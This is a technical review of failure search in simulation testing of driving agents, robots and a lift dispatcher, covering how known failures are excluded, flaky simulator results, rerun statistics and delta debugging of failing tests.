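An exclusion list taken straight from the Parking or Humanoid log would thus consist mostly of configurations that the agent now passes. With exact matching, these entries do little harm, because each excludes one test that would probably pass anyway. They become harmful if the tester also excludes the area around each entry. Indago starts from old failures because new ones may lie nearby, and a wide exclusion would make the search skip those areas to avoid a failure that no longer occurs.

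The list also omits configurations that the agent passed in the log but now fails. If a search returns one of these, it counts as novel under the rule, which is reasonable because nobody had recorded that failure. But a tester who skipped every configuration in the log, because the agent had already passed the ones not listed as failures, would miss all 406 of these new failures on Humanoid.

Refreshing the list takes fewer simulations than rerunning the log, since only the entries marked as failing need another run. The full logs contain 132 such entries for Parking, 663 for DonkeyCar and 836 for Humanoid, all more than the 50 tests Xu and colleagues allowed each search. Their novelty rule uses the original labels.

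Not every change means that the agent learned or forgot something. On Parking, most changes were from failing to passing, as expected of an agent that improved. On Humanoid, changes in the two directions were almost equally common, which chance alone could produce. If a configuration fails 40% of the time, the probability of a failure followed by a pass is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, the same as for a pass followed by a failure. Agents also take random actions during training to explore, so a single unlucky action may have caused a logged failure.

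### Novel failures and replays

Indago's classifier learns only from configurations and their results. DreamTest's surrogate is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops step by step. It learns from the observations, actions and rewards in the log. Given a new configuration, it generates several imagined episodes without running the simulator or the agent. At each step $t$ it predicts the agent's action and the next state, as well as the probability $e_t$ that the episode ends there and the probability $f_t$ that such an ending would be a failure. One episode's score is

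$$s=\sum_t e_t f_t,$$

and the configuration's score is the average over all its imagined episodes. Suppose an episode has a 20% chance of ending at step 1 and a 40% chance each of ending at steps 2 and 3. If the failure predictions are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.46.

The imagined episodes matter most on DonkeyCar. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with a simple classifier that used the same learned representation, a standard measure of how well the method ranked failures fell by more than half. On Humanoid, the measure hardly changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

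They combined each surrogate, an ensemble of ten models, with three search methods. Ranking draws 3,000 random configurations and tests those with the highest scores, while the genetic algorithm and hill climbing start from logged failures. The table gives the number of novel failures found in 50 tests, averaged over ten runs.

| Surrogate and search method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
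| DreamTest, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Indago's classifier, ranking | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Best result with any other surrogate and search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Rerunning logged failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero by definition. DreamTest's best result is significantly better than the best result with another surrogate on Parking and DonkeyCar, but not on Humanoid (p = 0.10). This comparison uses each surrogate's best search method, which a tester would not know beforehand. With the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, Indago's classifier found 5.5 novel failures and DreamTest found 3.8.

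The raw failure count for that DonkeyCar search is misleading. The search produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests, apparently three times as many as ranking, but 33.0 of them exactly matched failures in the log. Ranking found three times as many novel failures as the search did.

The rules for valid roads probably contribute to the replays, in addition to the surrogate's accuracy, which can trap the genetic algorithm near a known crash. A road may not cross itself or turn too sharply, and Indago's genetic algorithm ignores any mutation that breaks these rules, leaving the road unchanged. Hill climbing also struggled with these rules on DonkeyCar, taking 30 to 40 hours per run because it repeatedly failed to build a valid road close to the one it started from.

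Xu and colleagues removed the replays from the count after the search had tested them. Comparing a configuration with the log requires no simulation, so a tester could discard the matches first and use those 33 tests on other configurations. These might still be slight variants of the same roads.

### A copy that differs in the fourth decimal

Exact matching is easy to evade. In Humanoid, each of the 47 starting values can vary by ±0.03, so rounding to four decimals still leaves about 600 possible values for each. Changing any one of them by 0.0001 makes a known failure count as new, although the robot would probably fall in the same way. Rounding also makes the minimum difference inconsistent. The values 0.01004 and 0.01006 count as different because they round to 0.0100 and 0.0101, while 0.01006 and 0.01014 count as equal.

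Indago's mutations are nearly always large enough to pass this test. In Humanoid, a mutation changes one value by a random amount of up to 0.03, which leaves the rounded value the same only about once in 600 times. In effect, a failure passes if the search changed the old configuration at all. Many mutations are large, such as turning the parked car by half a circle, so a novel failure may well be a real discovery, but the rule cannot distinguish such failures from near-copies.

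As stated, the rule also compares tests only with the log, so if one search returned the same new failure twice, both tests would count as novel.

A wider threshold would catch more copies, but someone has to choose how wide. Humeniuk and colleagues chose theirs using about 100 driving scenarios that they had sorted by hand into similar and distinct ones. A small sideways shift can still make two similar crashes look different in the raw numbers, so the team also grouped crashes by their events.

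### Between 2 and 40 kinds of behaviour

Since near-copies pass the matching rule, Xu and colleagues also compared what the agents did. They recorded the car's position for Parking, the height of the torso for Humanoid and the distance from the centre of the road for DonkeyCar. They then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the novel failures into $k$ clusters of similar runs. They repeated this for every $k$ from 2 to 40, which avoids choosing one number of behaviours. A search's score is the number of clusters in which it found at least one failure.

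With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters on Parking and Humanoid for almost every $k$. On DonkeyCar, several other surrogates did better for small $k$, but DreamTest led for large $k$. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest was clearly ahead on Parking and Humanoid but weaker on DonkeyCar. With hill climbing, it had a large lead on Parking and performed similarly to Indago's classifier on Humanoid and DonkeyCar.

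Part of this lead comes from the number of failures. A search that finds seven failures can cover at most seven clusters, however varied the failures are. As $k$ rises, similar failures end up in separate clusters and the score approaches a count of failures. This may explain why DreamTest's lead with ranking on DonkeyCar appears only at large $k$. Drawing the same number of failures from each method before counting clusters would separate variety from quantity.

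The clusters also depend on how long each run lasts, because Xu and colleagues extended shorter runs with zeros. In Humanoid, the torso height is at least 1 until the robot falls, so each added zero differs by at least 1 from the height of a robot that is still standing. The distance between two runs is at least about 7 if the robots fall in the same way but 50 steps apart, compared with only 2.8 for two 200-step runs whose heights differ by 0.2 throughout. For this agent, the clusters may therefore show when the robot fell more than how it fell.

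More importantly for exclusion, Xu and colleagues clustered only the novel failures, so a search could cover five clusters of behaviour that all appear in the old log. Biagiola and Tonella had clustered old and new failures together. On Humanoid, Indago's failures covered more clusters than the logged ones. On Parking and the driving agent, both sets covered the same clusters, although the failures were distributed differently within them. At that level of detail, the search had found new configurations for these two agents but no new kind of behaviour.

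A tester could exclude known behaviour by rerunning the logged failures with the final agent. The tester would then cluster those that still fail along with the new failures, and count only the clusters that contain no logged failures. The same runs would update the old labels. Behaviour archives make a similar comparison during the search, but a log of only configurations and results does not record the final agent's behaviour.

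### One run per test

Xu and colleagues ran each proposed test only once, so they acknowledge that the labels and failure counts are noisy. They also acknowledge that novelty and behaviour clusters are only proxies for distinct faults. Repeating every experiment ten times makes the averages more reliable, but it does not show whether a particular novel failure would happen again.

Biagiola and Tonella describe the simulators for Humanoid and the driving agent as non-deterministic. They ran each configuration in these simulators ten times and counted a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. A configuration that fails 30% of the time has a 30% chance of counting as a failure after a single run, but only about 5% under their rule. In their Humanoid experiments, random testing found about one failure in 100 configurations, whereas 6.6% of the logged configurations failed in the single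 rerun for DreamTest. The two studies may not have used the same trained agent, so the stricter rule may explain only part of the gap.

The stricter rule can also miss faults worth knowing about, such as a robot falling three times in ten from the same pose. Recording the number of failures out of ten would keep that information. It would also help distinguish log entries that are out of date from those that were never stable, though this requires rerunning the unchanged agent.

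## Random seeds and unstable verdicts: two driving simulators

If a robot falls three times out of ten from the same starting pose, the pose alone does not determine whether it falls. Chance also affects the result, and it enters a simulation in two ways.

Designers deliberately add randomness to make a simulator more realistic. For example, other drivers may choose their actions at random, and a virtual laser scanner may randomly lose some of its weaker readings. A random number generator determines these events, and it repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the environment seed. A tester who fixes the seed should therefore get the same driver actions and the same lost readings in every run.

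Unintended variation comes from how the simulator's software runs, and setting a seed doesn't remove it. A simulator does many jobs in parallel, such as moving traffic and drawing camera images, and they can finish in a different order each time. Because computers round results, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a tiny difference in a car's position can grow large enough to cause a crash. Some programs also schedule work by the computer's clock instead of simulated time, so a slower machine can give a different result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that seeds should in theory make runs repeatable, but that several common simulators vary anyway.

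Engineers call a test flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others although nobody has changed anything.

### Ten runs of every scenario

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for unintended variation in two simulators by running each scenario ten times. In CARLA, which runs on a game engine, a driving system called TransFuser++ drove 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, a small neural network drove 1,000 randomly generated routes.

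The results varied in 96 of the CARLA scenarios (43.6%) but in only 3 of the 1,000 MetaDrive scenarios. The driving systems and routes were also different, and the MetaDrive routes had no pedestrians or cyclists, so these figures don't directly compare the simulators.

The CARLA figure also includes scenarios that fail every time. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed between runs, so a scenario with one crash in one run and two in the next is flaky. In one of the flakiest scenarios, another car cuts in front of the tested car. In one replay, a severe crash stops the tested car, and in another, it recovers from a lighter collision. Both replays violate the rule against collisions. The share of scenarios that sometimes pass and sometimes fail is therefore probably lower than 43.6%.

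An earlier study by the same team, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), found varying results in 40 of 128 scenarios in an older version of CARLA. In the flakiest scenario, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run. The car's behaviour looked the same each time, but the collision sensor recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions.

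In that study, MetaDrive did not set up each new scenario properly after the previous one, so the team had to reset it explicitly. After this fix, none of the 200 scenarios varied. A search for failures runs thousands of tests in sequence, so a tester should repeat any failure in a freshly started simulator before excluding anything.

### Where the runs diverge

Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor readings and driving commands of repeated runs step by step to find where the variation begins. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them by the second observation. The most common source was therefore the way the simulator sets up a scene, not the driving system. They suggest that repairing the set-up might make CARLA much more repeatable. However, once two runs have diverged, the comparison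 cannot show whether later steps would have added differences of their own.

They also multiplied the similarities of all the steps together. In CARLA, the product fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after two minutes. The CARLA product can fall this low even when individual steps are very similar, because 12 seconds contain 480 comparisons and an average similarity of 99.5% is enough to do this.

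The number of violations per run varied most for two CARLA requirements. Among the flaky scenarios, its standard deviation averaged 0.47 for keeping up with surrounding traffic and 0.32 for avoiding other vehicles. A known fault in CARLA's collision detection may explain part of the variation for avoiding other vehicles. The standard deviations for all other requirements averaged below 0.1, and Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that testers can rely on those requirements.

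That conclusion is too general, because the averages include many scenarios in which a requirement hardly matters. The standard deviation for collisions with pedestrians averaged 0.01 but reached 0.63 in one scenario. For comparison, it would be about 0.5 if the car hit one pedestrian in half of the runs. A tester should therefore check the particular scenario, even if the requirement is stable on average.

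### Fixed seeds, changing verdicts

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) fixed the random seeds, the starting state of the traffic lights and the type of every vehicle in CARLA, and turned on the simulator's deterministic mode. They ran each test ten times and counted it as flaky for a requirement only if it passed that requirement in some runs and failed it in others. The table gives the share of flaky tests in three of their set-ups.

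| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from objects and pavement | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |

Fixing the seeds was thus not enough to make the verdicts stable, and the amount of variation depended on the driving system as well as the simulator. BeamNG's high figures may include some intended randomness, because it offers no way to fix the types of the other vehicles or the traffic lights. In a simpler BeamNG set-up with an empty road, only 1% of tests were flaky, but such tests cannot reveal failures that involve another car.

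Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests with unstable scores. In eight of them, the car suddenly spun in some runs, and in another the streets disappeared from under it. These look like faults in the simulation. In nine others, the car hit another vehicle in some runs but not in others, which could be a real weakness in the driving system. A tester who discards all flaky tests loses these possible weaknesses along with the simulation faults. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding flaky tests, 1% to 5% of the total, from its dataset. That is reasonable for training a predictor, but a search for failures should keep a crash that happens in one run out of five.

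*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a crash in Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and cut off a waiting vehicle. It crashed in 4 of 20 runs of the same scenario.

They also collected 658 collisions from eight test generators and reran each scenario nine times. Each round of reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. The other 187 depended heavily on chance, with each round reproducing between 50% and 68% of them.

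### What reruns do to a search

Amini and colleagues also tested how flakiness affects a random search. One version ran each candidate test once, and the other ran it ten times and kept the lowest score. They ran each version 20 times, with 50 candidates per search. The version with reruns found significantly lower scores for every requirement in all three set-ups, and between 12 and 888 more failures. The figure of 888 looks too high for a single requirement, because only flaky tests can add failures, and no requirement in the earlier experiment had more than 744 flaky tests out of 1,000.

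The version with reruns also used ten times as many simulations. Suppose that every input fails in 20% of runs. With 500 simulations, running 50 candidates ten times each would reveal about 45 failing inputs, while running 500 candidates once each would reveal about 100. In a random search, reruns never reveal more failing inputs on average than the same number of new tests, because ten runs of one input reveal at most one failing input. Reruns are useful because they show how often an input fails.

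A classifier can reduce the number of simulations needed by predicting from one run whether a test's score is likely to vary. With Pylot, this cut the number from 10,000 to 3,631, although the lowest scores found were slightly higher.

### Failures that recur in another simulator

Reruns in one simulator cannot show whether the simulator itself causes a failure. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore built MultiSim, which tests every road in two simulators during the search. It looks for roads on which the car strays far from its lane, by a similar distance in both simulators. It also rewards tests that differ from earlier ones, to make the failures more varied.

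They then reran a selection of the failures five times in a third simulator and called a failure valid if all five runs failed. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An older method, which searches two simulators separately and then exchanges their tests, reached 65%. The comparison with single-simulator searches favours MultiSim somewhat, because a failure from a single simulator had to recur in ten runs, five in each of two other simulators.

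The results also depended on the choice of simulators. The pair BeamNG and Donkey reached 99% with one lane-keeping system but only 25% with another. For the first system, searching in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, whose main benefit was returning fewer invalid ones.

Requiring the simulators to agree is also a form of exclusion, and it can remove real faults. If only one simulator models skidding accurately, a failure caused by skidding will appear only in that simulator, and MultiSim will reject it.

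### Three meanings of a failing input

When results vary, a tester has to decide what counts as a failing input. Let $\rho(x,s)$ be the robustness value of input $x$ with seed $s$. The failure probability of the input is the probability that a run with a randomly chosen seed fails:

$$p(x)=\Pr_s\bigl[\rho(x,s)<0\bigr]$$

If the simulator also varies in unintended ways, the probability includes that variation, and the tester can estimate the probability only by running the same input repeatedly with new seeds.

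A search can look for a failure at one fixed seed, a failure at any seed, or an input whose failure probability exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose each seed shifts the toy system's input by a fixed amount $w$, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, so that the robustness value becomes $\rho(x+w)$. Without the shift, region A runs from 1 to 3 and region B from 7.75 to 8.25.

| What the search looks for | Failing inputs around A | Failing inputs around B |
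|---|---|---|
| Failure at one seed, for which $w=0.3$ | 0.7 to 2.7 | 7.45 to 7.95 |
| Failure at any seed | 0.5 to 3.5 | 7.25 to 8.75 |
| Failure probability above 20% | 0.7 to 3.3 | 7.45 to 8.55 |
| Failure probability above 60% | 1.1 to 2.9 | none |

Fixing one seed takes the fewest simulations, because a single run shows whether an input fails if the simulator is otherwise repeatable. All the earlier methods then work unchanged. But the results apply only to that sequence of random events. If the tester excludes 0.7 to 2.7 and then changes the seed, the search can return 2.9, which fails with 60% of seeds and belongs to the same failure.

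Counting an input as a failure if it fails at any seed finds even the rarest problems. But in realistic traffic, almost every input may fail at some seed, because some sequence of events will make the other drivers behave badly enough to cause a failure. The failure regions then merge and cover most of the input space, so excluding them leaves little to search.

A threshold filters out such freak events, but it requires the tester to run each input many times, and it can remove a whole failure mode. B never fails on more than 50% of seeds, so a 60% threshold would remove it, even if its failures are the more dangerous ones.

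### Excluding an input, a seed or both

The narrowest exclusion, which rules out one pair of input and seed, achieves almost nothing. If the search has found $x=2$ with seed 17, it can return $x=2$ with seed 18, because this input fails at every seed. With 32-bit seeds, it could return the same failure more than four billion times. In CARLA, even the excluded pair can produce different behaviours, because the same seed can lead to different runs.

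Excluding the input for all seeds removes these copies but can hide other failures. In one CARLA scenario from the earlier study by Osikowicz and colleagues, the tested car and a red car reached a four-way junction at the same time. The tested car crossed safely in some runs, but in others the two cars blocked each other or collided. In one run, the tested car got stuck, then drove on and hit the red car and a motorcyclist. If a tester saw only the blocked junction and excluded the scenario, the search would never report the collisions.

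The toy system behaves similarly if the random shift can be up to 3 in either direction. Input 5 then fails in A when the shift is below −2 and in B when it is above 2.75. Excluding this input because it fails in A also removes a way to find B.

Extending the ball to cover seeds as well as inputs does not solve the problem, because the distance between seed numbers is meaningless. The generator turns seeds 17 and 18 into unrelated sequences of events, so a ball around seed 17 would wrongly exclude seed 18. It could also miss a distant seed that produces almost the same traffic.

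The tester can avoid this by searching over the disturbances, as adaptive stress testing does with pedestrian movements and sensor errors. In the toy system, $w$ becomes a second input, and A becomes the band where $x+w$ lies between 1 and 3, which the tester can exclude with one condition. Excluding a failure is harder with real disturbances, since those at the pedestrian crossing consist of twelve numbers per time step, or 600 over 50 steps. The tester also needs access to the disturbances, which the team testing the aircraft collision avoidance system did not have.

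A search cannot choose unintended variation, but a tester can sometimes record it. Huai and colleagues traced the varying results in Apollo to the timing of messages between its modules. The planning module, which decides the car's path, always gives the same output for the same input. They recorded the messages during each failing run, reconstructed what the planner had received and replayed it. This reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions. The replay helps with debugging and checking a repair to the planner, but it does not show how often the messages would arrive with that timing.

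The search can also exclude a behaviour instead of an input. It may then return to the four-way junction, where a collision would count as a new failure but another blocked junction would not. This requires a way to decide whether two runs show the same failure.

### How many reruns are enough

If an input fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ runs all pass is

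$$(1-p)^n.$$

An input that fails in 20% of runs, like the Apollo scenario, passes ten reruns in a row with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 0.107. The probability falls to 0.055 with thirteen reruns and 0.044 with fourteen, so a tester who wants less than a 5% risk of missing the failure needs fourteen.

| Failure probability | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
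|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure probability when no run fails. At 95% confidence, the limit is 4.9% after 60 passing runs and 26% after ten. The 124 CARLA scenarios whose results never varied in ten runs could therefore include some that vary fairly often.

A strict rule for accepting failures can instead reject inputs that usually fail. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco required five failures in five runs in the third simulator. This rule has about a two-in-three chance of rejecting an input that fails 80% of the time.

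The run in which the search first found the failure should not count towards the estimate, since the search chose the input because it failed in that run. Suppose every input fails in 1% of runs. A search with 1,500 simulations would find about 15 failures, scattered at random. Excluding a ball around each would remove large parts of the input space without excluding any particular fault. Failures taken from an old log are subject to the same selection.

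### When a region may be excluded

Excluding a region is useful if the known failure is common there, and safe if other failures there are rare. Both conditions depend on the seeds as well as the inputs, so a tester can check them together.

The tester should first rerun the failing input with new seeds until the failure recurs, up to fourteen times. If the input fails 20% of the time, this takes about five runs on average. If the failure never recurs, its rate is probably below 20%, and the tester should record it but not exclude the area around the input. A failure that recurs once may still be rare, since an input that fails only 5% of the time has about an even chance of failing again within fourteen runs.

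The tester then draws 60 inputs at random from the proposed region and runs each one once, with a new seed each time. The tester may exclude the region if the known failure appears often enough to be worth avoiding and no run fails in a different way. Other failures then affect at most about 5% of runs in the region, at 95% confidence. The tester can still exclude the region if some runs pass, but if many do, a smaller region would probably be enough.

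Each of the 60 inputs needs only one run, because the limit applies to the region as a whole. For the same reason, the check can miss a small part of the region where a different failure always occurs. In the original toy system, which has no random shifts, B fills 5% of the range from 0 to 10. If a tester proposed to exclude the entire range because of A, 60 random runs would have a 4.6% chance of missing B. If B were a hundred times narrower, the check would almost certainly miss it.

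If one of the runs fails in a different way, the tester has found a new failure and should shrink or split the region before checking it again. The check therefore also serves as a small search of an area the main search would have stopped visiting.

One run took about 2 minutes with BeamNG, 5.6 with Pylot and 12 with Transfuser on the computer that Amini and colleagues used, so 60 runs would take about 2, 5.6 and 12 hours. Lowering the limit on other failures from 5% to 1% requires 299 runs, or about 28 hours with Pylot. Checking ten regions at the 5% level would use 600 of the 1,500 simulations allowed in the ARCH-COMP competition. A tester with a small budget may do better to exclude only a few large regions that the search keeps returning to, and to remove other repeats after the search.

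## Deciding whether two runs show the same failure: a lift system and two robots

Excluding a behaviour requires a rule for recognising it when it recurs. Debugging requires the same rule, because an engineer who shortens a failing test must know whether the shorter test still shows the original failure. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta developed such a rule for systems whose results vary between runs, and tried it on a lift system and two kinds of robot.

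The lift system's dispatcher, from the company Orona, decides which lift answers each call. It uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices, while the lift simulator is deterministic. Each test is a full day of real traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The Leo Rover is a small wheeled robot that steers around a track using a camera and a neural network, and it fails if it leaves the track. The randomness in its runs comes from the simulator's physics, image processing times and message delays between programs. The other robot is an arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that turns images and a written instruction into movements. The model generates the movements from random noise, so the same scene can lead to different actions. The arm is given a task, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, and fails if it does not finish in time.

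### Cutting a failing input down

Delta debugging removes parts of a failing input as long as the failure persists. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes an algorithm that splits the input in two and tests each half. If one half fails, the algorithm discards the other and repeats. If neither fails, it splits the input into smaller pieces, tests each piece, and then tests the input with each piece removed in turn. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

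Suppose an input has eight elements, and the failure needs elements 1, 7 and 8. No half or quarter of the input fails on its own. But the input still fails without its second quarter, so the algorithm drops elements 3 and 4. It then removes 5 and 6 in the same way, and finally 2. This takes 19 tests. In a real case, a web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced these to three.

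The result is only locally minimal, because removing two elements together may preserve the failure even when removing either one alone does not. For example, a program that crashes a compiler may contain an unnecessary pair of brackets. Deleting one bracket makes the program invalid, so the compiler rejects it before reaching the code that causes the crash, but deleting both might leave a valid program that still crashes the compiler. Finding the smallest failing input for certain could require testing every combination of elements, which is impractical for long inputs.

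Hildebrandt and Zeller also expected short inputs to help with duplicate bug reports. The browser's developers had more than 370 reports waiting for someone to simplify them, and one minimal test can cover several current and future reports. A tester who wants to exclude a known failure needs a similarly general description of it.

### Cutting when the result varies

If a shortened test passes, the cut may have removed something essential to the failure, or the failure may not have occurred that time. Valle, Ali and Arrieta therefore run the original test 30 times. One test can fail in several ways, so they group the failures by their measured characteristics. The largest group becomes the target unless the user chooses another. A tester looking for distinct failures could shorten the test once for each group.

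The algorithm drops everything after the failure, then removes the first half of what remains. The rover, for example, starts halfway along its recorded path, with the position and heading it had there. The algorithm runs this shorter test 30 times and makes two comparisons.

One comparison concerns frequency. If the target failure occurs in $k_0$ of $n$ runs of the original test and $k_1$ of $n$ runs of the shorter one, the cut is acceptable when

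$$\frac{k_0/(n-k_0)}{k_1/(n-k_1)} \le 1.68.$$

If the original shows the failure in 20 of 30 runs, the shorter test has to show it in at least 17. This rule wrongly rejects about 9% of shorter tests that still fail two-thirds of the time, and wrongly accepts about 29% of those that fail only half the time.

The other comparison is between the failures themselves, such as where the rover left the track. The algorithm uses the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. It accepts the cut if every p-value is above 0.05, so it treats the failures as the same unless it finds a difference. With only three target failures in each group, the lowest p-value the exact test can give is 0.1, so the algorithm would accept the cut however different the failures were.

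This default is risky for exclusion because a rare new failure could count as known when there are too few runs to tell it apart, and the search would then avoid it. The tester should instead require evidence that any difference is small before treating two failures as the same.

Running every shortened test 30 times is slow, so a faster version of the algorithm starts by running each one once. It provisionally accepts the cut if the failure belongs to the target group and its measured value lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the group's mean. Otherwise it runs the test 30 times. If the test does not pass this validation, the algorithm goes back through the stored versions of the test until it reaches one that does. It also validates the final result, so it can undo an early mistake even after making further cuts. The faster version took significantly less time in 6 of 14 tests, cut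 significantly more in 5, and was not significantly worse in any.

Another variant first looks for a moment when the system is at rest, such as when all the lifts are still. Different decisions by the dispatcher can lead to the same resting state, which makes it a good place to start a shorter test. The variant helped in some of the lift tests, but in one it added an average of 43 minutes.

### Shorter tests that fail more reliably

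The table gives average results for this last variant, with 30 runs per validation and five reductions of each test.

| System | Cut in the time needed to reach the failure | Time taken by one reduction | Runs of the reduced test that show the target failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts, six tests | 83% to 96% | 1.7 to 3.6 hours | 95% to 100% |
| Rover, three tracks | 60% to 84% | 3.3 to 6.8 hours | 93% to 100% |
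| Arm, three long tasks | 93% | 5 to 10 minutes | 75% to 99% |

The arm's results are all the same size because every reduction reached the smallest number of steps the set-up allowed. The failures might need fewer steps than that.

The reduced tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. Valle, Ali and Arrieta suggest that a long run contains more random events that can change the outcome, and that shortening it removes many of them. Part of the increase probably comes from the method, because the frequency rule limits how far the failure rate may fall but not how far it may rise. The shortened rover test also starts from a state recorded during a failing run, so it skips the random events that brought the rover there. Its failure rate measures how likely the failure is from that state, not how often the rover reaches it, so a tester also needs the original test's failure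 rate to judge how much the failure matters.

The number of runs per validation affected the rover most. On one track, reduced tests reproduced the failure only 56% of the time when each validation used ten runs, compared with 100% when it used 30. Using 40 runs took longer still, and the average cut on that track fell from 78% to 33%, probably because more runs help the Mann–Whitney test detect small differences, so it rejects more cuts. On another track, the cut was larger with 40 runs, but the difference was not significant.

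### From a reduced input to an exclusion region

Valle, Ali and Arrieta reduce tests to make debugging easier. They do not use the reduced tests to search for other failures, so the idea of using them for exclusion is an inference. If a failure persists after the tester removes a condition, the tester can leave that condition out of the definition of the exclusion region. For instance, if the last stretch of a track is enough to make the rover fail, the tester can exclude every track that contains that stretch, whatever comes before it.

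A made-up rover test has three features, each between 0 and 1: bend sharpness, light brightness and ground grip. The rover leaves the track whenever sharpness is above 0.8, but the tester does not know this. The search has found a failure with sharpness 0.95, brightness 0.3 and grip 0.6. The rover passes an ordinary test in which all three are 0.5.

The tester changes one feature of the failing test at a time to its ordinary value. The rover still fails with ordinary brightness or ordinary grip, but it passes with an ordinary bend, so the bend's sharpness matters. Four more runs, each halving the gap between a passing and a failing sharpness, narrow the limit to between 0.78 and 0.81.

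The tester can now exclude every test with a sharpness above 0.81, at any brightness and grip. This removes about 95% of the known failures. A ball of radius 0.2 around the original failure would remove only about 11% of them, and a ball large enough to cover them all would also remove most of the passing tests. If the rover has a second fault that appears when the brightness is below 0.1, the search can still find about four-fifths of those failures, because they occur on gentler bends.

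This example is simpler than most real systems. The tester tried only one other value each for brightness and grip, and a very high grip might have prevented the failure. Sharp bends could also cause a different failure on slippery ground, which the exclusion would hide. Random runs from the proposed region can reveal both problems.

Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, automated this kind of check. They widen a counterexample into a box of inputs and accept the box only if 1,300 random inputs from it all fail. A box in which 1% of the inputs pass has about a two-in-a-million chance of being accepted. When an input passes, they shrink the box to exclude it and test again with new samples.

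Their results show why changing one feature at a time can mislead. In one test of an automatic transmission, the throttle followed seven values over time. Changing them one at a time suggested that only the fifth mattered. When all seven varied together, four had to stay within narrow ranges for the failure to occur, and two did not matter. In a test of an insulin controller, the failure depended on only 4 of 111 inputs, including the time and size of the first meal, so an exclusion region for it could leave the other 107 unrestricted. But for another requirement on the same controller, the region was very narrow in every direction, so excluding it would achieve little.

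The method needed 10,000 simulations of the insulin controller for each requirement before it began checking boxes. It also assumes that repeating a run gives the same verdict, because a single passing run is enough to reject a box.

A description of what makes a test pass is less useful for exclusion. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, look for small changes that turn a failing test into a passing one. In one transmission test, the engine exceeded 4,750 rpm within ten seconds. Their tool lowered the first and sixth throttle values and raised the second brake value. The last two changes take effect only after more than 16 seconds, so they cannot affect the result if the limit covers only the first ten seconds, as in the competition benchmark. If a tester used all three conditions to define the exclusion region,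 it would be too narrow, and the search could return copies of the same failure. Even without the unnecessary changes, some inputs that don't meet a condition that guarantees a pass may still pass.

### When the reduced test shows a different failure

Cutting an input can also replace one failure with another, which software testers call slippage. Hypothesis' *When multiple bugs attack* gives an example. A test checks that the average of a list of numbers lies between the smallest and the largest. It can fail because of infinite values or rounding errors, but after cutting, it fails on an empty list, which has no smallest number. Excluding empty lists would not exclude the original failure.

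*Qcheck in industry* (2013), a set of slides about the random testing tool QuickCheck, also reports that other bugs usually shrink to the most likely one, which testers have to exclude before they can make progress. In *Find More Bugs with QuickCheck!* (2016), Hughes, Norell and Smallbone automated this exclusion by changing how the tool generates tests. In some cases, their method found bugs that a competing approach missed. Excluding the most common failure first also prevents later reductions from slipping into it.

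Grouping the failures protects against slippage only if the groups are right. For the rover, one standard algorithm split failures into three groups although their positions varied by only about 5 centimetres, a negligible distance on these tracks. Another algorithm put them all in one group. Grouping by position can also merge distinct failures, because different steering mistakes can make the rover leave the track at almost the same place. To tell these apart, the tester would need to record something else, such as heading or speed. If the right grouping is unclear, splitting too finely is safer for exclusion. The search may then return a known failure again, which wastes time, but merging two failures could hide a new one.

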